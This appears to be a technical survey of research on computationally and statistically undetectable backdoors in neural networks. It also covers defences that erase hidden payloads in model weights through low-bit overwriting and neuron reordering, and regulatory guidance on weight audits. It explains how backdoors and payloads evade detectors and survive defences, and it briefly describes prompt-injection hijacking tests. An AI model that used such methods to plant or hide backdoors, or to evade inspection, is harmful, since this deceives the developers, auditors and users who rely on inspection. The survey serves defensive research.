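Researchers prove that a backdoor is computationally undetectable by showing that anyone with a good detector could use it to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. These proofs cover the models that the attacker's method typically produces, unlike the proof that finding Guo and colleagues' reordered networks is NP-complete. But they describe how hard detection becomes as models grow, and usually don't specify how large a model has to be before detection is impractical.

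### Signatures and random features

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor, then tells paying customers which small changes to their applications will guarantee approval. The bank's tests on past applications are very unlikely to include an application with the right changes.

Their black-box theorem applies to any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Finding a single input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers is as hard as forging a signature, even for someone who has all the weights. An inspector therefore can't reconstruct the trigger by searching for inputs that make the model misbehave. Seeing other people's successful inputs doesn't help either, a property the researchers call non-replicability.

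But an inspector who reads the weights might still notice that the model contains something extra. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature-checking part from such an inspector, and it would be obvious to one who had a reference copy for comparison.

The white-box theorems prove that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. They cover far fewer models, only networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, where training adjusts just the output weights. For one design, called random Fourier features, detecting the backdoor would require an efficient solution to certain lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers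 depends on the difficulty of such problems. For the other design, which uses ReLU neurons (which output zero when their total input is negative), the proof relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

In both cases the firm can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Whoever holds the key can then change the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly.

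Undetectable backdoors make it hard to certify that a finished model is robust, meaning that small changes to an input never change its answer. Even if a training method always produced robust models, an undetectable backdoor for that method would let someone make a model that looked the same as a robust one to every efficient inspector but could be fooled on every input.

The white-box theorems do not apply if the bank controls the randomness used in training. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, or generate them jointly with several other parties, at least one of them honest. The firm would also have to prove that it had used the numbers correctly, which Goldwasser and colleagues expect to take considerably more computing than the training alone. This works if the bank is only buying computing power, but it is much harder to apply if the bank is paying for expertise, because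 there may then be no agreed training method to check against.

The bank could also try to disable the backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. The bank could also train the network further, but the researchers proved that the signature-based backdoor can be made to survive any amount of further training. They left open whether the white-box backdoors can too.

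The lattice-based backdoor is undetectable, but it may be of little use to its owner. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that the key holder needs much smaller changes to an input than naturally occurring attacks do. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

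### A working version

The random-features backdoor was mainly theoretical for four years, until *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, September 2026) implemented it with ordinary scientific software. In the main experiment, the backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time and a clean one 68.4%. The real key changed 86.9% of the backdoored model's answers, while a random key changed 48.9%. The researchers traced the real key's shortfall to one of their parameter choices, and after they corrected it, the real key changed at least 99.8% of answers.

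They compared backdoored and clean models with six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the models' behaviour, and found no significant difference. The researchers worried that the tests might be too weak to detect anything, so they also compared two clean models and again found no difference. This is some evidence that the tests don't raise false alarms, but not that they can detect a backdoor. To show that, the researchers would have had to run the tests on a model with a backdoor known to be detectable.

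The networks were also tiny, with at most 128 input values. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the lattice problem to be hard at this size, and they didn't try to design a detector for this backdoor. Their experiment shows that the backdoor works and that some standard tests fail to detect it. Undetectability still depends on the proof, which may not apply to networks this small.

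They also point out that a company might catch the attacker without examining the model. The key holder makes the same change to an input every time, so a company that records its inputs might notice the repetition.

### Obfuscated networks

Goldwasser and colleagues had considered using program obfuscation to hide a backdoor in the weights of larger networks. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is very hard to understand. The best-studied form, indistinguishability obfuscation, applies to two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input. It guarantees that no efficient algorithm can tell which of the two an obfuscated version came from. This guarantee doesn't cover a clean model and a backdoored one, since their outputs sometimes differ, and Goldwasser's team thought it too weak for a simple solution.

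Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, found a solution by redefining an honest model as one that its trainer also obfuscates before release. They proved that any training method followed by obfuscation allows a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

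The theorem applies to deep networks of any design, and an extension applies to language models if the attacker also has a suitable way to hide signals in text. But Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues call them far from practical because the obfuscation is very inefficient.

Companies may, as the researchers argue, have good reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But a model obfuscated in this way would look nothing like the checkpoints on Hugging Face, and an inspector could refuse to approve it. Alternatively, the inspector could ask for the original network and the random numbers used to obfuscate it, repeat the obfuscation and compare the results. A match would show that the company had added nothing during obfuscation, but the inspector would still have to audit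 the original.

Kalavasis and colleagues discuss some defences that don't depend on detection, but say that an attacker could adapt the backdoor to withstand them.

### Undetectable with unlimited computing power

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved the first of these results that doesn't depend on the inspector's computing power. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers from a bell curve. It stays fixed during training and has fewer outputs than inputs.
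- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so that a small change in what they receive can't cause a very large change in the output, or a large change a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

If the first layer has n inputs and m outputs, the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models is at most of order

√(m/n)

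apart from logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and 1,000 outputs, this is about 0.03. The bound covers the whole model, including every weight, so it also limits how much the backdoor can affect accuracy.

The researchers also showed that the bound can't be improved much, because a simple test gets close to it. The test adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, and this total is slightly lower on average in backdoored models. Their formulas imply that the test would be right about 50.4% of the time in the example with a million inputs.

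Even a weak test can be useful to an inspector who receives many models from one supplier. The researchers' demonstration network had 784 inputs and 256 first-layer outputs, and at that size the test would be right about 58% of the time. If the supplier had delivered 100 such models and backdoored either all of them or none, combining the evidence from all 100 would give the right answer about 98% of the time.

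For any input, the key holder can find a very different one that produces nearly the same output. The demonstration used a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar pictures. The holder could alter a picture of a boot so that its list was much closer to the original's than another boot's list was. A system that relies on such lists to recognise things could therefore miss a match or report a false one. But the holder can't make the network carry out commands or produce whatever output they choose.

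Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, an outsider can't efficiently find a pair of inputs with outputs anywhere near as close. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the holder's lead by the ratio between the smallest output difference an outsider can achieve and the holder's own. The theorem guarantees a ratio of at least about

2^(n/m) / (β × √(n × m))

where β describes how much the later layers distort distances. The ratio is astronomically large for a million inputs and 1,000 outputs, unless the distortion is extreme. For the demonstration network, however, the formula gives only about 0.02 even before dividing by β. Ignoring unknown constants, the theorem therefore promises the holder nothing at that size.

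The demonstration worked anyway, but the researchers didn't calculate how far its models were from clean ones. They explain that their experiments exceeded the theorem's predictions because very strong backdoors are no longer statistically hidden. They think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss these backdoors, but they haven't proved it.

The easiest defense is again to control the randomness. The first layer never changes, so a customer who supplies it can check that the finished model contains exactly the same numbers. A customer with a trusted copy of that layer can make the same check. Otherwise, the customer could replace the layer with new random numbers, but would then have to retrain the rest of the network.

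Like Guo and colleagues' hidden networks, this backdoor could serve as a watermark for an honest developer, because nobody else could produce the matching inputs.

### Pretrained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about models closer to the ones people use. It applies to trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers (layers in which every output depends on every input), as many standard designs do.

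The game requires a distribution of clean models, but a trained classifier is a single set of weights. The researchers therefore created a distribution by adding random noise to some of the weights in the final layers. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus a change in one hidden direction. They proved that telling it apart from the noisy clean model is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

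In the sparse PCA problem, the inspector receives t lists of d random numbers. Either all the numbers are independent, or the lists vary more than they should along a hidden direction v that involves only k of the d positions. In terms of the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together, the inspector has to choose between

I and I + θ × v × vᵀ

where I is the matrix for independent numbers and θ is the strength of the extra variation. A strong signal is easy to find. The theorem assumes that no efficient method can find the signal if θ grows more slowly than

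k × √(log d / t)

The main evidence for this is a link to the planted clique problem, in which someone has taken a large random social network and made a small group of people in it all friends with each other. If the group is smaller than the square root of the number of people in the network, nobody knows an efficient way to detect it. The resulting guarantee is weaker than is usual in cryptography, because the inspector's advantage over random guessing must shrink towards zero as the layers get wider, but may do so slowly.

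Choudhary and colleagues tested three network designs on three collections of small pictures, with ten backdoored and ten noisy clean models for each combination. The trigger worked on an average of 61% to 99.6% of pictures, depending on the combination. They then ran three published detectors, which had a mean advantage of 0.12.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Noisy clean models flagged | Mean advantage |
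|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.21 |

Neural Cleanse was useless here. Its mean advantage is above zero only because the researchers ignored the sign of each difference. With ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged a third of the models at random would have a mean advantage of about 0.17. UNICORN flagged almost twice as many backdoored models as clean ones, but it missed more than two-thirds of the backdoored ones.

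None of these detectors was designed for this backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues say they didn't need to test one that was, because the theorem covers every efficient detector. But the theorem applies only if the signal is weak enough, and in their experiments θ was between 128 and 1,164 times k. The square root in the formula is less than 1 for these networks, so the signal was hundreds of times stronger than the scale the theorem depends on. The researchers reply that the ratio of θ to k doesn't seem to increase with the width of the layer. Three different designs are too few to establish this, and even if it were true, it wouldn't show that detection is hard at the sizes they tested.

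The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. The backdoor reduced accuracy by up to 9.1 percentage points, while the noise alone reduced it by at most 0.24. For example, ResNet-18 identified house numbers correctly 94.3% of the time with noise alone and 85.2% with the backdoor. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could probably have caught most of the backdoored models in that group just by measuring it. The inspector in the theorem's game does know this, because the clean distribution is public. Measuring accuracy would help much less with the vision transformers, a newer design, which lost at most 1.4 points.

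### The noisy reference

The comparison with noisy models raises a separate problem that would remain even if the signal were much weaker. Choudhary and colleagues argue that because the noisy model behaves like the original, a sound detector must accept it as clean. If the detector can't tell the backdoored model from the noisy one, it must accept both. In tests, the noisy models gave the same answer as the originals on 97.2% to nearly 100% of pictures.

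This argument is valid for detectors that must pass every harmless model, but real inspectors can be stricter. The theorem doesn't rule out a test for the noise itself. Publishers don't normally add random noise to a few columns of a finished classifier, so an inspector could reject every model that showed signs of it. Rejecting a noisy model without a backdoor would formally be a false positive, but there would be hardly any such models.

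Comparing the weights with a reference copy would immediately reveal the noise. If the publisher admits to adding it, the theorem applies, because its proof holds even if the inspector knows the original weights. But at the strengths used in the experiments, the comparison would probably still expose the backdoor. The reported figures for ResNet-18 imply that the largest singular value of the weight difference would be more than ten times what noise alone would produce. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked for the same kind of concentrated change in adapters.

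Controlling the training randomness doesn't help here, because the attacker edits the model after training. Removing the backdoor is possible but unreliable. After further training on a small number of clean pictures, the trigger's success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1% in one combination and stayed above 99% in two others.

### How far this is from a deployed language model

The table compares what each theorem requires with an ordinary language model whose weights are public.

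| Result | What the theorem requires | An ordinary open-weight language model |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | An inspector who doesn't look for the backdoor in the weights | Anyone can examine the weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer of random weights that never change | Has many layers, and training changes them |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscation of every model, including honest ones | Not obfuscated |
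| Bogdanov and colleagues | A fixed random first layer, and later layers that preserve distances | Has a trained first layer, and nothing forces later layers to preserve distances |
| Choudhary and colleagues | An image classifier with fully connected final layers, compared with noisy copies | Produces text, and its publisher doesn't normally add such noise |

The signature-based backdoor is the closest to practical use because it needs no special architecture. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that it could be a workable attack. It matters most when people outside the company can use a model only through a website or an API and cannot read its weights.

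An ordinary ReLU neuron can violate the distance-preserving condition, because it outputs zero for every negative total and so can erase the difference between two inputs. In their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues used a modified neuron that avoids this. Their network also had to output lists of numbers instead of one of ten labels, because no layer after the first may have fewer outputs than inputs.

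Because of these gaps, nobody has proved that backdoors in language models are undetectable in the ordinary setting. They can still be hard to detect. Khilar's detector failed against an attacker who knew how it worked, even though the attacker used no cryptography. The theorems do rule out a practical test that works on every kind of model, however its supplier built it. An inspector who can insist on a standard architecture and training method avoids some of the cases where backdoors are provably undetectable, but still has no proof that the model is safe.

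Like the networks in the white-box proofs, language models start training from random numbers, which the developer chooses and outsiders rarely check. Goldwasser and colleagues asked in 2022 whether someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in those starting values that would survive training. None of the later theorems resolves this question for a network in which training changes every layer.

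## Removing hidden content without finding it

Someone may be able to destroy hidden content in a model without being able to tell whether it's there. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

A defender can remove stored data without finding it because the receiver usually needs exact bits in exact places, while the network still works if its weights are roughly right and correctly connected. Sanitisation scrambles the bits or their positions while keeping the weights close enough, and connected in the right way, for the network to work. A defender can apply it to every model, without choosing a detection threshold or risking the rejection of a clean model. The measures of success are how much of the payload survives and how much worse the model gets.

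### Overwriting the low bits

The most direct method is to replace the low bits of every weight. If the new bits don't depend on the old ones, they contain no information about a payload that was stored there, so no key or error-correcting code can recover it. Foundjem and colleagues prove this for their tool, GrayShield, which overwrites the lowest 19 of the 23 fraction bits in FP32 weights. This can change a weight by up to about 6% and leaves only four of the original fraction bits, three fewer than converting the model to BF16 would.

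GrayShield was compared with six other methods on small language and image models. The payloads were a 134-kilobyte malicious script and a 9-megabyte malicious program, encoded in five ways, some with error correction. A destroyed payload should have about 50% of its bits correct, as a random guess would.

| Method | Payload bits still correct | Change in accuracy (points) | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
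| GrayShield | 50.0% | +0.10 | 0.05 s |
| Overwriting with one fixed pattern | 50.0% | −0.13 | 0.04 s |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 50.2% | −0.17 | 0.9 s |
| Fine-tuning on 256 clean examples | 54.5% | −0.45 | 13.2 s |
| Adding random noise | 61.8% | +0.04 | 0.6 s |
| Changing selected weights | 91.2% | −0.07 | 1.5 s |
| Flipping random bits | 98.3% | −0.02 | 2.6 s |

It is hard to tell whether GrayShield works better than the simple fixed pattern. Foundjem and colleagues prefer GrayShield because its results varied less and it shifted the distribution of the weights about 25 times less. But the variation has little to do with security, because a fixed pattern happens to match some payloads better than others, and the receiver learns nothing either way. The accuracy figures don't settle the matter, because each test used 512 examples, so a single example changes accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

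The guarantee covers only the bits that GrayShield overwrites. By default, GrayShield skips the model's embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and its final classifier, so a payload there would survive. The experiments used only FP32 models with at most 125 million weights. BF16 has just seven fraction bits, and Foundjem and colleagues don't establish how many of those a defender could overwrite without harming the model.

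Rounding the weights to 8 bits worked about as well here, and many users already do it to save memory. It doesn't help with a model that was already rounded to 8 bits before the user received it, which may still have room for a small payload.

### Payloads that survive small changes

Low-bit payloads are the easy case. MaleficNet's designers built its payloads to withstand small changes to the weights.

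Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *NeuPerm*, tried adding random noise to four image classifiers with MaleficNet payloads. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 barely affected either the classifiers or the payloads. At 0.001, ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 80.8% to 48.8%. Destroying the payloads took a standard deviation of 0.1, which reduced all four classifiers to chance accuracy.

In *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (2025), Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues found that pruning and retraining did little better. They hid MaleficNet payloads of 100 to 10,240 bytes in ResNets of five sizes. Every payload survived the removal of half the weights. Removing 75% destroyed the payloads in the three largest networks, but those networks kept only 76% to 79% of their original accuracy. Retraining for 50 passes through the training data cost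 almost no accuracy but destroyed the payload in only one of the five networks.

Gilkarov and Dubin report much more damage from pruning: ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.8% when they removed 5% of its weights. Pruning normally removes the smallest weights, which does little harm at 5%, so they may have chosen the weights differently. Either way, pruning looks like a poor defence against this kind of payload.

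### How reordering works

Reordering changes the weights' positions drastically without changing what the network computes. A simple two-layer network computes

output = W₂ × ReLU(W₁ × x)

The matrix W₁ turns the input x into the values of the hidden units, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and W₂ combines the results. Let P be a permutation matrix, which shuffles any list it multiplies. Its transpose Pᵀ undoes the shuffle, so Pᵀ × P has no effect.

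The defender replaces W₁ with P × W₁, which shuffles the hidden units, and W₂ with W₂ × Pᵀ, which makes the next layer expect them in the new order. Since ReLU treats each value separately, shuffling before it gives the same result as shuffling after it:

W₂ × Pᵀ × ReLU(P × W₁ × x) = W₂ × Pᵀ × P × ReLU(W₁ × x) = W₂ × ReLU(W₁ × x)

Suppose there are two hidden units, the first with weights 2 and −1 and the second with weights −1 and 4. The output layer multiplies their values by 3 and 2. For the input (3, 1), the network computes

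first unit: 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5

second unit: −1 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 1

output: 3 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 17

Swapping the two units, along with their output weights, doesn't change the output. The units' values are now 1 and 5 and the output layer's weights are 2 and 3, so the output is still 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17. (Swapping only the first layer would have given 13.) The numbers in the file were 2, −1, −1, 4, 3, 2 and are now −1, 4, 2, −1, 2, 3. Every position holds a different number than before, so a receiver who looks for bits in fixed places gets the wrong ones.

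A MaleficNet receiver has the same problem, because it uses a known pattern to add up many weights, and after the shuffle the weights no longer line up with that pattern. Error correction can repair some wrong bits, but not a payload that is wrong nearly everywhere. Reordering should also disable the hidden networks that Guo and colleagues built, because the keys to those networks rearrange weights by position, though nobody seems to have tested this.

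### Two defences from 2025

Gilkarov and Dubin used this method, which they call NeuPerm, on the four image classifiers and on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They hid up to nine malware samples in each with MaleficNet and measured the signal-to-noise ratio, which shows how clearly the hidden pattern stands out. Extraction fails when this ratio is below 1. The ratio ranged from 1.3 to 8.1 before reordering and was negative in every case afterwards.

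Three of the classifiers kept exactly the same accuracy, and the fourth lost 0.002 percentage points, or one image out of 50,000. Llama's average score on a reading test went from 18.09 to 18.01 out of 100. This small drop is reassuring, but a model that scores so low may not be a sensitive test of damage.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also destroyed every payload in their five ResNets by reordering, with no loss of accuracy. Their version puts each layer's output back in order while the network runs, rather than adjusting the next layer's weights, and this made the networks 26% to 48% slower.

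NeuPerm avoids this delay by building the shuffle into the next layer, as in the two-unit example. It can't move every weight, because many networks have shortcuts that add a layer's input to a later layer's output, and the two lists have to be in the same order. NeuPerm moved all the weights in one classifier, 76% to 88% in the others, and about 60% in Llama. Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge that a payload small enough to fit in the unmoved weights would survive.

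### Why no weight should stay in place

Wood and Stringer tested how much this gap matters. They hid payloads in one matrix at a time in TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and tried 100 times to remove each kind. Their own method succeeded every time, and the table shows how often NeuPerm did.

| Location of the payload | MaleficNet | Low bits, small payload | Low bits, large payload | Signs |
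|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attention layers | 77% | 77% | 98% | 98% |

NeuPerm fails on the embeddings because it never moves them. Wood and Stringer solve this by also shuffling the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it, so its order has to change in the same way throughout the model, including in the embeddings. In TinyLlama, this shuffle moves all the weights.

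NeuPerm's failures in the attention layers are due to chance. It shuffles these weights in large blocks, and TinyLlama has only four blocks per layer, which can be arranged in 24 orders. A small low-bit payload fits in the first block, and 6 of the 24 orders leave that block in place. The payload should therefore survive 25% of the time, close to the 23% observed. A large payload fills all four blocks and survives only if none of them moves, which happens in one of the 24 orders. The MaleficNet payload survived only if at least two blocks stayed in place, which happens in 7 of the 24.

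Wood and Stringer therefore use only derangements, which are shuffles that leave no block in its original place. Four blocks have nine derangements. The program draws shuffles at random and discards the roughly 63% that aren't derangements, which takes little time.

The result also exposes a mistake in the theory behind NeuPerm. Gilkarov and Dubin had calculated that even if each bit had a 99% chance of staying in place, a payload of 1,000 bits would survive only

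0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.004%

of the time. This assumes that the bits move independently, but all the bits in a block move together. Larger models have more blocks, though not many more. Llama-3.3-70B has eight, so a small payload in the first would still survive a random shuffle 12.5% of the time.

To erase a message stored in the order of the rows, the defender has to shuffle those rows. Shuffling only the list of numbers passed between layers would leave most of the message intact, so Wood and Stringer also shuffle the units inside each feed-forward layer. This erased the picture they had hidden in Mistral 7B.

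Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues got their perfect score on one small model, against hiding methods they already knew about. They expect that someone could design a payload to survive reordering. A shuffle may also be reversible, since *Find the Lady* (2023) describes a method for putting shuffled neurons back in their original order.

Each new model design needs its own reordering program, and the defender has to load the weights without running any code that came with them. The published code for *NeuPerm* has a patent pending and a licence that forbids commercial use. Reordering can also destroy an honest developer's ownership watermark, so Yakushev, Abud and colleagues (2026) treat it as an attack and are trying to make watermarks that withstand it.

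### The cost compared with 8-bit rounding

In practice, reordering slightly changes a model's answers because of rounding errors. Wood and Stringer compared this effect with that of converting the weights to Q8_0, a common 8-bit format that most users consider nearly lossless. The figures for reordering are the worst of five trials.

| Difference from the original model | TinyLlama, reordered | TinyLlama, 8-bit | Mistral 7B, reordered | Mistral 7B, 8-bit |
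|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same most likely next token | 98.69% | 97.60% | 98.61% | 98.43% |
| Divergence between the predicted probabilities | 0.0006 | 0.0021 | 0.0019 | 0.0010 |
| Largest change in any token's score | 1.6 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

Reordering did less damage than 8-bit rounding to TinyLlama on all three measures. On Mistral, reordering preserved the original model's top choice slightly more often than rounding did, but changed its probabilities more overall. The same was true of the average trial. Another 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), did more damage than reordering to both models on every measure.

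The damage from reordering is also easier to undo. When Wood and Stringer ran TinyLlama in 32-bit arithmetic, the average divergence fell from about 0.0005 to less than a billionth. Rounding the weights to 8 bits loses information permanently, but someone who already plans to run an 8-bit version gets protection against low-bit payloads without any further loss. It is less certain that 8-bit rounding removes MaleficNet payloads. According to Gilkarov and Dubin, MaleficNet's designers expected quantisation to remove them but didn't demonstrate it.

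### Why backdoors survive

The equation for the two-layer network holds for every input x, including one that contains a trigger, so a reordered model has the same backdoor. The same algebra works when a network runs backwards, so the pictures that Amit and colleagues' classifiers had memorised should survive reordering too. Overwriting low bits is no more promising, because it is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, and that behaviour includes the backdoor.

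Removing a backdoor means changing how the model responds to an input the defender has never seen. Defenders usually try fine-tuning the model on clean examples, but the results vary widely. In Choudhary and colleagues' image classifiers, fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in one case and left it almost fully effective in two others.

This unreliability makes sense because the training algorithm adjusts weights to reduce errors on the training examples. If the neurons that respond to the trigger stay at zero on all of them, those errors don't lead it to change their weights. Fine-tuning can still break a backdoor as a side effect of changing other weights the backdoor depends on. The signature-based backdoor from 2022 can survive any amount of further training.

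A defender also has trouble checking whether the removal worked. Choudhary and colleagues knew the trigger, so they could measure its success rate before and after fine-tuning. To a defender who doesn't know the trigger, the model in which fine-tuning worked and the models in which it failed would all look equally well behaved.

### Correcting the answers instead of the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues use a different method that works even on backdoors nobody can detect. They treat the suspect model as a black box, run it on inputs other than the suspicious one, and use those outputs to work out what the correct output for the suspicious input should have been. They never use the model's own output on the suspicious input.

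The idea comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45 safely, pick a random number, such as 80, and ask the program for three other results:

37 + 80 → 17

45 − 80 → 65

17 + 65 → 82

The random number cancels out, leaving the right answer. Each of these questions is effectively random, so even if the program is wrong about 37 + 45, it gets all three right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

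Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models that predict a number, provided the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. For a suspicious input, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, runs the model on both, and extrapolates to the suspicious input. If the model outputs 34 at a distance of 8 from the suspicious input and 40 at a distance of 10, the output rises by 3 per unit of distance, so it should be 10 at the suspicious input. The model may have a backdoor that makes it output 500 there, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the defender never runs the model on that input. The defender repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median to protect against the occasional bad point.

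Each of the two points, taken separately, must be equally likely to fall anywhere in the range of inputs. The attacker can then spoil the calculation only by making the model wrong on many ordinary inputs, which would show up in an accuracy test. Adding noise to the suspicious input doesn't give this protection, because an attacker can corrupt all the answers near that input.

Extending a line also magnifies small errors. If the second answer had been 40.1 instead of 40, the estimate would have been 9.6 instead of 10. The magnification grows with the number of inputs, n. To guarantee a final error of at most δ, the basic theorem requires the suspect model to be accurate to within δ/(20 × n) on nearly all inputs. With 100 inputs, the model's error must be 2,000 times smaller than the final error the defender will accept. A refined version modestly reduces the magnification, from a factor of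 n to n^0.9 ignoring constants, or from 100 to about 63 for 100 inputs. It also needs some correctly labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the true answers isn't malicious.

Another construction produces a whole clean model instead of one answer at a time. It applies when the inputs are lists of yes-or-no values and the true answer depends mainly on a few strong patterns among them, as in a shallow decision tree. Any sufficiently accurate model must contain those patterns, so the defender can find them by querying the suspect model. The defender then measures each pattern's strength on fresh, trusted data. The attacker's choices therefore have almost no influence on the clean model.

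All these guarantees require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a random sample of labelled examples. They also require the inputs to be spread evenly over their range and the true answers to have the assumed structure. The defender often has to assume this without being able to check it, and the guarantees no longer hold if the assumption is wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such assumption is necessary. If the true answers follow no pattern, the answers to other inputs reveal nothing about the answer to the suspicious one, and cleaning the model takes at least as much work as training a new one. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models. For a language model, someone would first have to find a structure in language that lets them calculate the right response to one prompt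 from the responses to random others.

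## What a weight audit can assure developers and regulators

Sanitisation destroys most stored payloads but leaves backdoors in place, so anyone approving a model still needs to know what an audit would prove. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have published rules or advice that cover tampered models, but none of the main documents requires weight inspection or defines a passing result.

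### European rules

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For these systems, the European Commission's *Article 15* calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent and detect model poisoning, which it defines as the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. This would cover a recruitment tool that a company built by fine-tuning a backdoored model from a public site. It might not cover a tool that used the downloaded model unchanged, but the same paragraph also mentions "model flaws".

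"Where appropriate" gives the company discretion. It could commission a weight audit, or it could check the publisher's hash, limit what the model can do, and argue that this was enough. The article sets no detection rate or false-positive rate, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant measures, so an agreed test for poisoned models could come later.

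These requirements don't apply yet. According to the copy of *Article 15* kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A draft European standard for the same systems, *prEN 18282*, covers technical and organisational solutions, but its summary repeats the article's list of attacks and the qualifier "where appropriate".

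The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, written when the Act was still a proposal, explains that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. A provider might therefore meet part of it with controls outside the model, such as an output filter.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate obligations. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk".

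Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accept that they will often have to use "at least the state of the art" to manage a model's risks, and that they need to evaluate the model throughout its life. The chapter doesn't prescribe weight audits, but if audits became good enough to count as the state of the art, signatories might have to adopt them without any change to its text.

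The chapter's security measures are meant to protect the model from unauthorised release, access or theft, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. An insider who hid patients' scans in a model could get past these measures, because the company would authorise the release.

### American and British guidance

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines model poisoning as directly modifying a trained model to insert malicious functions. NIST acknowledges that organisations may be unable to audit weights as they often can open-source software. Scanning model files for ordinary vulnerabilities helps with some risks, but finding poisoned models will take new methods. NIST advises treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that a malicious output does limited damage.

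NIST's taxonomy is guidance and does not set a standard that a model must pass. NIST deliberately does not address how an organisation should decide whether to use a model, given the growing variety of attacks and the limits of the defences.

The US government also tests foreign models through NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST, the centre's tasks include evaluating "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, but its published evaluations have concentrated on other questions.

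CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists no examination of the Chinese model's weights and no search for triggers, although the testers had everything they needed for a weight audit. They downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on their own cloud servers. They measured its ability at programming, science, mathematics and cyberattacks, tried to hijack it, and checked whether it refused dangerous requests.

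The hijacking test comes closest to testing for a backdoor. The testers put malicious instructions into the emails, calendar entries and documents that the model read while working as an agent, and none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. But the test simulates an outsider who writes an email. A backdoor comes from someone who trained or edited the model, so a model with a backdoor could pass this test every time.

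*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber capabilities. The two institutes first published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's 27 July deadline for releasing the weights. CAISI (2026) also evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and estimated that its capabilities were about eight months behind those of the leading models. Neither evaluation gives a model a pass or a fail for hidden content.

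The government may have looked for backdoors without publishing the results. In an article for Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the government kept the results internal for months. The administration also plans to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

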